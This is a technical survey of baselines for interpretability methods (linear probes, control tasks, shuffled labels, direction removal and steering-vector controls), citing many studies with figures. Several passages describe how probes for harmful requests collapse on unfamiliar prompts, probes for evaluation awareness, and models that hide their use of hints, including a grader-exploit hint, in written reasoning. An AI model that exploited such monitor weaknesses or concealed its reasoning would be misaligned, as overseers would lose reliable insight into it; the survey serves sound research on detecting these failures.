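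Another check is to change the concept in the input and see whether the output changes as the score predicts. Pfau and colleagues trained a network on images of lymph-node tissue after raising the contrast of the cancerous samples, to encourage the network to use contrast as a clue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3 per cent and measured the change in the output. RCAV correctly predicted which image's output was more sensitive to the change for 83 to 92 per cent of image pairs, depending on the layer. TCAV's sensitivity scores did so for only 45 to 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This check can expose a wrong direction even when its scores are stable, but it requires a concept that researchers can change without altering the rest of the input.

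## Which baselines show that a linear probe has found a concept?

A linear probe can separate striped from unstriped photographs perfectly without having learned anything about stripes, because a layer with many units lets it fit almost any labels. Cover's function-counting theorem, which *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) restates, gives the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate. For N points in d dimensions, with no d + 1 of them on one hyperplane, that number is

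2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Three points in a plane have eight possible labellings with two labels, and a straight line can separate all eight. For four points it can separate 14 of 16. In general, a hyperplane can separate every labelling of up to d + 1 points, and exactly half the labellings of 2(d + 1) points.

In a layer with 2,048 units, a probe can therefore fit any labelling of up to 2,049 examples. With 50 striped and 50 unstriped photographs, it can reach 100 per cent accuracy on the training set even if the labels are random. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the training images for all 148 concepts in their experiments were perfectly separable. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports the same for 152 of 168 combinations of text dataset and layer.

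Perfect separation also leaves the direction undetermined, because many boundaries separate the examples equally well. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite solution, since scaling up the separating weights always reduces the loss. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that training with stochastic gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, while training with Adam gives significantly different weights.

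### What held-out examples repair

Testing the probe on new examples shows whether it has only memorised its training labels. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss will get about 50 per cent of new photographs right, give or take 5 percentage points if there are 100 of them.

This test doesn't detect a confound that is present in both the training and the test set. Suppose 90 of 100 striped photographs show fabric, but only 10 of 100 unstriped ones do. A probe that detects only fabric is 90 per cent accurate, and a random split into training and test sets won't change that.

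*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for harmful requests in seven language models. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, accuracy was at least 98.8 per cent. On two other collections that contained only harmful requests, the probes detected between 0 and 43 per cent. They correctly classified 79 to 95 per cent of prompts from a new harmless collection, so they labelled most unfamiliar prompts as harmless.

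After such a collapse, the probe may still rank prompts by harmfulness better than chance, because its scores may have shifted while the threshold stayed the same. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) set a threshold that caught 90 per cent of unsafe prompts in one dataset but only 19 to 34 per cent of toxic prompts in another. Yet the probes' AUC on the second dataset was between 0.67 and 0.84, where guessing would give 0.5. Researchers who test a probe on new data should therefore report AUC as well as accuracy.

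A stricter split within one dataset also helps. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as killing a person and killing a Python process. He divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, and tested each group with a probe trained on the other seven. Associating "kill" with danger would do little to help a probe classify the held-out group.

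### Shuffled labels

The permutation test described for TCAV also works for probes, with accuracy or AUC as the score. It can rule out the possibility that a result comes from the probe's flexibility or from trying many layers.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes predicted whether answers to medical questions were correct. Their AUC was 0.71 to 0.77 with the real labels. With shuffled labels, it averaged 0.488 over all layers, but was as high as 0.622 when the researchers took the best layer for each combination of model and writing style. A score from the best layer should be compared with shuffled scores that are also from the best layer, which narrows the gap considerably here.

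One shuffle is not enough when there are few independent examples. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) used 100 shuffles to judge probes on models of brain recordings. A probe that distinguished Alzheimer's disease from another dementia had an AUC of 0.670, but the AUCs from the shuffles had a standard deviation of 0.106, and nine of them were at least as high as the probe's, giving a p-value of 0.099.

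A probe that detects only a confound also beats shuffled labels. The shuffled-label control in the medical study therefore can't rule out spurious structure, though the study concludes from it that the probe detects correctness instead.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control that preserves one shortcut. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. ELMo cannot have encoded these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined

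selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have achieved most of its score by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, a common form of regularisation, did not help.

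Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are unlike natural language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. The objection matters most when word identity largely determines the real label too. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found selectivities of 0.21 to 0.65 for linear probes that predict the inflection of German words, but only about 0 to 0.11 for probes that predict which dictionary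 word they belong to. Memorising words would solve both the dictionary-word task and its control, so low selectivity on that task doesn't mean that the models fail to encode word identity.

The same idea works for any confound the researcher can label. In the fabric example, the researcher would shuffle the "striped" labels separately among photographs that show fabric and those that don't. Fabric still predicts the shuffled labels with 90 per cent accuracy, so a probe that detects only fabric has a selectivity of zero. A perfect stripes probe has a selectivity of 10 points.

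*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares probes with a shuffled-label control in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when the researchers insert it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, but other differences between states at the same position might.

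### What the words alone can predict

For language models, the most obvious confound is vocabulary. A text-only baseline trains a simple classifier on the words of the prompt rather than on the model's activations. Wang and colleagues found that classifiers using counts of words and word pairs separated their harmful and harmless prompts with 84 to 100 per cent accuracy, mostly above 95. The probes' near-perfect scores were therefore weak evidence that the activations contained anything beyond vocabulary.

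*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) puts several baselines side by side for a probe that assigns descriptions to one of ten emotions:

| Method | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the initial token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Classifier on weighted word counts | 54.6% |
| Best probe, at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The best probe scores 53 points higher than the shuffled-label baseline but only 9 points higher than the word-count baseline. The 9-point difference is the relevant one for claims about what the network adds to the words.

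How much a probe outperforms a text-only classifier depends on the test set. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, Tsatsos's probes had an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from another benchmark, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier to 0.640, so the smallest margin was only 0.03.

Whether a probe beats its baselines also depends on what it predicts. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probed the activations just before a model began its answer and compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines built from features of the prompt. The probe beat that baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B when predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Its lead was about 3 points at most, which was within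 the noise, when predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct. Kazei warns that small margins are biased slightly towards the probe, because its score is the best from 29 layers and the baseline's is the best from four classifiers.

If a linear probe is more accurate than a classifier trained on word counts, the layer makes some information that predicts the labels easier to extract than word counts do. That information could be a confound that word counts miss, such as a sarcastic tone. The network computes the layer's activations from the text, so the network up to that layer and the probe together form a text classifier. Higher accuracy therefore cannot prove that the probe has access to information absent from the text.

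### An untrained network

Comparing probes on the trained network and a randomly initialised copy shows how much of a probe's success depends on the network's training. Random layers scramble their input but keep most of its information, so a probe may still recover a good deal of it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. The gap grew in later layers, so training may still have contributed something. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

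Researchers have to decide which parts of a model to randomise for a baseline. To test for geographical knowledge in Pythia-160M, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates, and a probe after the random layers still explained 38 per cent. Probes on the trained model's final layers explained significantly more than those after the random layers. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether any part of training mattered, rather than whether the later layers added anything.

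Training a network sometimes barely improves a probe's score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used 32,054 molecules to probe a network that designs molecules. The probe's score for drug-likeness was 0.586 in the trained network and 0.581 in an untrained one. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training had changed something that these probes didn't measure.

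If a probe scores as well on an untrained network as on the trained one, its score isn't evidence that the network learned the concept. The concept may still be present, and the trained network may still use it. A probe can also score higher on the trained network because training made a confound easier to read.

### Random directions

A random direction is the easiest baseline to beat. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared random vectors in six models with directions trained to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. The trained directions reached an AUC of 0.7 or more, while the random ones stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

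Individual random vectors stayed close to 0.5, which rules out the possibility that almost any direction would separate the two groups. Their average alone could not show this because it is inevitably 0.5, as it was for TCAV scores from random pairs. But the test prompts and the ordinary prompts came from different datasets, and a direction for any consistent difference in style would beat random vectors just as well.

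### Removing a direction

Removal tests whether a network's behaviour depends on a direction. The researcher subtracts each activation vector's component along the direction while the network runs, and compares the effect with that of removing a random direction. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a fitted direction reduced an unwanted behaviour from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. It did change the wording of most responses, so it wasn't too weak to have any effect.

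Comparing a concept direction with a random one can exaggerate how specific the concept direction is. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that removing a concept direction reduced the separation between groups by a mean of 66.3 per cent, and that the median effect was 2,552 times that of removing a random direction. In a layer of width d, a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction, so the ratio mostly reflects the layer's width, as the paper acknowledges.

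A control direction is fairer if it has the same variance as the concept direction. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) found that learned directions held 1.6 to 4.8 per cent of the total variance, while random ones averaged between 0.05 and 0.26 per cent, so removing a random direction removes much less of the variance in the activations. In the same study, removing a direction learned from shuffled labels left the probe's performance largely unchanged.

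*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that removing one direction cannot establish whether the network needs the concept, because it rarely removes the concept. Suppose a layer stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. The network's performance collapses if its later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second, so neither result shows whether the network needs y.

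In every case Jiang checked, a new probe regained the original accuracy after the removal. He then removed directions repeatedly, training a new probe each time, until no probe beat chance or he reached a preset limit. The models included Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, which he had trained to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Removing 256 of 768 dimensions in this way reduced Mamba's above-chance accuracy by 89 per cent and Pythia's by 71 per cent, whereas removing 256 random dimensions reduced it by at most 2.4 per cent.

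The random control must remove as many dimensions as the probe's directions span, because removing many dimensions can lower accuracy even when they are chosen at random. In a transformer trained to track nested brackets, removing 100 random dimensions out of 128 eliminated 59 per cent of above-chance accuracy. Removing 32 dimensions eliminated 83 per cent when they were the probe's directions and 4 per cent when they were random.

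Removing only the first probe direction from Mamba had worsened performance by just 0.02 per cent. Activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so there was little to remove. Jiang traces such cases to a common preprocessing step, which rescales every activation to the same variance before training. Converting the probe back to the original scale then gives extra weight to activations that barely vary.

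### Why unregularised probes favour quiet directions

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show that fitting a probe without a penalty can produce the same problem. They compare ordinary least squares with ridge regression on regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class.

Their derivation uses the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated directions ranked by variance. Because the components are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each one can be calculated separately:

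w = cov ÷ (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the component's sample covariance with the target, σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is 0 for ordinary least squares.

Even a component unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance, typically σ × σ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by σ² gives a typical weight of σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so the weight of a component with very low variance shrinks towards zero.

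The next table applies the formula to three invented components, with 8,000 examples and a target variance of 1. Only the first is related to the target. The other two have covariances of the size expected by chance. The last column lists the covariances because the weights become proportional to them as the penalty becomes very large.

| Component | Variance | Weight, no penalty | Weight, λ = 10,000 | Relative weight, very large λ |
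|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Quiet noise | 0.0001 | 1.12 | 0.00009 | 0.0001 |
| Loud noise | 25,570 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 1.8 |

Without a penalty, the quiet component dominates the direction. Its activation barely varies, so it hardly affects the probe's predictions, and the probe can predict well while pointing almost entirely the wrong way. An extreme penalty causes the opposite problem by making the loud component dominate. For a target with two classes, this extreme corresponds to the difference of means.

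Emneby and colleagues give three signatures of a direction unrelated to the target:

- its covariance with the target is no larger than sampling error would produce
- the covariance does not reappear in a separate sample
- changing the activations along the direction does not move the output as it should

In a test on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people's years of birth, 3,976 of the 4,096 components at layer 8 had covariances with birth year within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 were outside that range, compared with about 11 expected from noise alone, so a small minority of components probably do carry information about birth years.

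For the intervention test, the researchers took two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. They replaced the first person's activation along the direction v with the second person's:

Δa = (v · a_source − v · a_base) v

The prompt ended just before the decade of birth, so the researchers could calculate an expected decade from the model's probabilities for the next digit. If the model uses v for birth years, the intervention should move the expected decade from 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the expected decade and the second person's true decade. As a reference, the researchers used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns a direction by minimising this loss directly.

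| Direction for birth year | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The least-squares probe predicted best, but intervening along its direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as not intervening. Intervening along the ridge probe's direction roughly halved the loss but still left a typical error of about 2.7 decades, so even this direction gives only partial control.

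The least-squares probe's weight was spread over many components, so a combination of them might have affected the output even though no single one did. Emneby and colleagues therefore ran DAS within the 100 most heavily weighted components, but it found no direction that affected the output.

A test on held-out data would have revealed the problem with this probe. When the researchers trained it on 80 per cent of the prompts, its error rose from 0.05 on those prompts to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In their second experiment, a held-out test did not reveal the problem. They probed a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, for which they could calculate the correct output exactly. On held-out sequences, the least-squares probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error, but intervening along its directions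 had almost no effect.

The small transformer is an extreme case. One component held 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight, although its variance was about 10⁻¹⁸, which is probably little more than rounding error. Discarding such components before fitting might have fixed much of the problem without a penalty. The Llama result is more relevant to ordinary probing, but it comes from one model and one target, and the theory doesn't cover the logistic probes that most researchers use.

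Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that gives the lowest intervention loss. In both experiments, the loss fell as the penalty increased, then rose again. They do not report whether choosing the penalty by held-out accuracy, as *RAPTOR* does, would have worked as well. The comparison matters because their method requires knowing the correct output after each intervention. That output is clear for a birth decade, but for a concept such as deception it is much harder to specify how far the output should move.

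## How far do steering results depend on contrast pairs and random controls?

Researchers usually judge a steering vector by whether adding it moves the model's behaviour in the intended direction, which is a looser standard than the intervention loss. The result depends on the prompt pairs that produced the vector and on the control vectors used for comparison.

### From prompt pairs to a vector

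A steering vector built from prompt pairs is the difference between two mean activations at one layer and one token position. The researcher multiplies it by a strength λ and adds it to the model's activations. The wording of the pairs determines what differs between the two means, and the token position determines which stage of processing the vector describes. Activations reflect an answer already given if they are taken at an answer letter in the prompt, and an answer still being computed if they are taken at the last token before the answer.

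Researchers often compute a candidate vector for every layer and token position, then keep the one with the strongest effect, according to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). As with probes from the best layer, a fair comparison requires selecting the random control the same way, by generating one random vector per candidate and keeping only the one with the strongest effect.

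*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how much steering depends on the prompts used to build the vectors, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. The seven prompt types were different combinations of three elements: an answer at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Each vector came from 250 pairs at layer 13, and the test questions always had the same format.

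Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which prompt types produced them. The most similar ones came from prompts that ended in an answer and also included examples, an instruction or both. Sampling noise does not explain the low values well. With the simplest prompts, vectors from 150 and 500 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 for most datasets. The 150 pairs were part of the 500, which inflates that similarity, but not nearly enough for sampling noise to explain a value of 0.07.

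Every prompt type moved the answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly best. If steering with one type worked well on a dataset, steering with the others generally did too, with correlations above 0.8 for many combinations. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative, so two vectors with the same average effect may work on different questions.

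### Uneven effects across inputs

Steering can also move some inputs the wrong way even when the average effect is in the intended direction. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they subtracted the other answer's logit from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, then measured how steeply this difference rose as λ went from −1.5 to 1.5. The slopes varied widely for every behaviour and included negative ones, and in several datasets almost half the questions moved the wrong way. The later study of prompt types found that about a third of all questions did so, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

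Tan and colleagues traced part of this variation to the answer format. They had randomised whether "A" or "B" (and "Yes" or "No") stood for the behaviour, so that the vector would not simply represent a letter. Yet many datasets were still easier to steer when the desired answer was a particular letter or word.

Suppose a vector shifts the logit difference by 1 towards the desired behaviour and by 1.5 towards the answer "A". Questions whose desired answer is "A" then move by +2.5, while those whose desired answer is "B" move by −0.5. The average is +1, but half the questions move the wrong way. Balanced pairs cancel the letter's contribution only if it is equally large in both halves of the data, and later layers may also respond more strongly to one letter than the other.

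A vector's usefulness can also depend on the prompt used to compute it. When Tan and colleagues added instructions to the system or user prompt, vectors that had worked well usually still worked, but their effects were weaker on average. Both models tended to respond well to steering on the same datasets, so the behaviour and its examples seem to matter more than the choice between these two models.

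### What predicts reliable steering?

In the study of prompt types, steering had larger effects and shifted answers the wrong way on fewer questions when the pairs' activation differences were more closely aligned with the steering vector. Alignment was measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector.

Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which also makes the steering vector shorter. If all the differences have length L, their average cosine with the steering vector is the steering vector's length divided by L. For the most steerable datasets, individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long (an average cosine below 0.25).

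The other predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. The study projected both groups onto it and computed

d′ = |difference between the two means| ÷ √(average of the two variances)

A larger d′ also predicted larger and more reliable effects, but this is not independent confirmation because d′ and directional agreement were correlated. The study repeated the analysis with trained classifiers, which separated the groups even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on, and a linear classifier can fit almost any labels to that few activations in a 4,096-dimensional layer.

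Directional agreement is more useful for comparing behaviours than for comparing prompt formats. When prompts included an instruction and did not end with an answer, the pairs agreed so closely that ten were enough for a stable vector (a cosine above 0.95 for most datasets). Those vectors steered no better than those from other formats. A likely reason is that repeating the same instruction in every pair adds nearly the same difference each time, so part of the agreement comes from the instruction's wording and any other confounds rather than from the behaviour.

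### Vectors for admitting to a hint

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used steering vectors to try to make models mention hints in their written reasoning. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of XML metadata, a way to exploit the grader or an unethical insider tip. The basic steering vector was the mean activation for reasoning that mentioned the hint minus the mean for reasoning that did not.

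Only the largest of the three models, Gemma-3 12B, responded reliably to steering. With the professor hint, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and by 10 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The increase on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 6 points, with a margin of error of 9 points.

These are the cosine similarities between that model's vectors for the professor hint:

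| Source of the vector | GPQA (layer 15) | MMLU (layer 10) | All three datasets (layer 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (layer 3) | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (layer 15) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| MMLU (layer 10) | 0.78 | 1 | 0.72 |

The 0.78 between GPQA and MMLU is the best evidence of a shared direction. The values in the last column are weaker evidence because that column's vector was computed partly from the same data as the others. The BBH vector is less similar to the others, but it also comes from a much earlier layer. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer for each vector separately, picking the one whose probe best predicted whether the reasoning would mention the hint, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the dataset from that of the layer.

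The vectors for different hints did not consistently point in the same direction. On GPQA, the professor, metadata and insider vectors for Gemma-3 12B had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, although they came from layers 12 to 41. The grader vector, from layer 7, had cosines of −0.13 to −0.20 with them. The smaller models' vectors showed no consistent alignment, and in Gemma-3 4B the grader and insider vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.84).

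When Nguyen and colleagues instead built vectors from templated text at one middle layer per model, the average cosine similarity between vectors for different hints was 0.71 to 0.88 in all three models. Using the same layer for every hint probably raised the similarity, but the templates also gave the contrast pairs similar wording. Despite this alignment, steering barely worked in the two smaller models.

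Vectors also did not need to be aligned for one to work on the other's dataset. The BBH vector made Gemma-3 12B mention hints more often on MMLU, although its cosine similarity with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. Across datasets and models, the effect of a transferred vector correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector on that dataset, but at only 0.22 with the effect of the transferred vector on its source dataset. The 0.97 is somewhat inflated because both effects were measured on the same test questions. When they were measured on separate halves of the questions, the correlation fell to 0.75, partly because the samples were smaller.

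Either the vectors share a useful component, or MMLU answers change this way under almost any perturbation. A random steering vector would have helped to decide between these explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test one. On MMLU, 29 per cent of answers began to mention the hint and only 3 per cent stopped, which is some evidence against mere disruption. On GPQA the figures were 22 and 16 per cent, which looks much more like disruption.

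### What does a random vector control for?

Researchers have several kinds of control vector to choose from, and each tests a different alternative explanation.

| Control vector | Construction | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Random numbers, with no preferred direction | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Covariance-matched | Random numbers with the covariance of real activations | Any push along directions in which activations normally vary has the effect |
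| Random pairs | Average difference between activations for unrelated texts | Any average of real activation differences has the effect |
| Flipped pairs | The original pairs, with positive and negative swapped at random | The labels within the pairs do not matter |
| Unrelated concept | Contrast pairs for another concept | Any coherent concept has the effect |

The usual random control is an isotropic vector of the same length as the steering vector, and real steering vectors can easily outperform it. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 72 altered prompts on which a model failed and moved the activations halfway towards those for the unaltered prompt. This corrected 51.4 per cent of the failures, compared with 2.8 per cent for isotropic vectors of the same length and 1.6 per cent for random vectors orthogonal to the correction. The experiment shows that direction matters,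 but not that one vector works for many prompts, because each correction came from the unaltered version of the same prompt.

However, the isotropic control may be too easy to beat because, as in the removal experiments, a random direction captures little of the variation in real activations. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 0.016. If real activations varied in only 60 of those dimensions, a random vector's projection onto them would have about 12 per cent of the vector's length. The rest of the vector would push activations in directions that may have little effect on the later layers.

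Experiments on GPT-2, a small early language model, support this concern. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added vectors of equal length to activations at a middle layer. Covariance-matched vectors changed the model's predictions more than isotropic ones did, and about as much as differences between two real activations. They also found that a vector from the current activation to another one has a larger effect, apparently because it subtracts the current activation. That would make it an unfairly strong control for a steering vector that doesn't subtract the current activation.

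Even covariance-matched random vectors may be too weak a control. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that, from layer 3 onwards, outputs were more sensitive to infinitesimal steps along differences between real activations than along isotropic or covariance-matched vectors. Real differences are therefore the safer basis for a control, at least for small steps.

### Three controls for one steering vector

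Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), an audit of a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, therefore scales every vector to change the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. It measures this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. An isotropic vector usually has to be longer to produce the required change, which makes it a stronger control.

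The real vector raised the score for the desired answer by 4.23 on average over 128 questions. Luo and colleagues compared it with multiple kinds of control vectors, using 320 of each. One kind was drawn at random from the eight directions in which activations varied most.

| Control | 95th percentile of the effect | Vectors that beat the real one | Standard deviation of cosine with the real one |
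|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 |
| Flipped pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 |

The isotropic vectors raised the score by an average of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's effect of +4.23. If the response were linear, their average would be close to zero, because a random vector and its negative are equally likely. The 1.12 must therefore come from a non-linear response to steering in any direction. Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90, nearly equal and opposite to +4.23, so the 1.12 doesn't show that a quarter of the real vector's effect was also generic. Reversal is therefore a useful additional control, and it takes little compute.

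The random vectors drawn from the eight main directions were much harder to beat. If the steering vector lay entirely within those eight dimensions, its cosine with such a random vector would have a standard deviation of 0.354. The observed standard deviation was 0.338, which implies that about 95 per cent of the steering vector's length lay within them. Many of these controls therefore had a large component along the steering vector.

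This overlap was even greater for the flipped pairs. The four that beat the real vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Flipping the labels makes the pairs' shared component largely cancel, which leaves a short vector, but much of what remains still lies along the original direction. Rescaling then restores its strength. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

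A = rms(dᵢ · u) ÷ rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i, u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them does not solve the problem. For this vector, A was 0.61, close to the observed 0.58.

When the differences lie mostly along the steering vector, both A and directional agreement are high. Flipped pairs are therefore the weakest test for the vectors that should steer most reliably. If every difference is identical, a flipped and rescaled vector is either the original or its negative, so about half of the controls match the real vector exactly, however well it steers.

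The vector failed the comparison with flipped pairs because the corrected p-value was 0.016, above the strict threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. It would have passed at 0.05. The audit also required the vector to beat the controls on the questions it affected worst, and it beat none of the three. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, another case of a good average with some strongly reversed effects. A vector for switching from English to French passed the corresponding tests in two models, so the standard can be met.

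Vectors for unrelated concepts avoid this built-in overlap with the original pairs, but they may not be a neutral baseline. gentic.news reported that unrelated vectors also affected behaviour in a safety evaluation of the open-weight model GLM-5. A single unrelated vector is therefore a poor control. Testing a range of them would show whether the effect is specific to the concept or also occurs with vectors for many other concepts.

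### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering vector can beat all these controls even if other vectors also work. In the example of zebras and stripes, the gradient for one photograph was (0.2, −0.1), and the vector (3, 1) gave a sensitivity score of 0.5. The vectors (2.5, 0) and (0, −5) give the same score, although (0, −5) points more than 90 degrees away from (3, 1). In a layer of 4,096 activations, the effect of a small step on one output for one input determines only the vector's component along the gradient, so the vector can vary freely in the other 4,095 dimensions.

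The same argument extends to all of a model's outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the outputs after a small step as

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where α is the steering strength and J is the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and so does v plus any multiple of v₀. The algebra is sound, but it requires such a v₀ to exist for every relevant input. A language model has far more outputs than a layer has activations, so its existence isn't guaranteed.

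Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated from 200 prompts that activations in Llama 3.1 8B varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. However, 200 prompts cannot reveal variation in more than 200 dimensions in any model. Pushing activations along a direction in which they don't normally vary could also still change the outputs, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between variation and effect on outputs.

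They also added random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, and found little difference in classifiers' ratings of the text. The added vectors had length 1 in that test, which is a negligible change if the steering vector is much longer. When the added vectors were as long as the steering vector, they moved the output logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as steering had, so the original and altered steering vectors were clearly not equivalent at the level of the logits.

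Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits more than adding an orthogonal vector to it. Replacement removes the steering vector's effect and adds the random vector's. If these two effects are equal in size and unrelated, replacement should move the logits √2 times as much as addition, so the ratio of addition to replacement should be about 0.71. The ratios for their Qwen model were 0.67 to 0.73, so the orthogonal vectors behaved like ordinary random ones.

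The audit of the sycophancy vector provides better evidence that vectors pointing in quite different directions can have similar effects. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 control vectors by their cosine with the real one. On average, those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73 per cent of the real vector's effect, and those at about 0.7 had 91 per cent. This result comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

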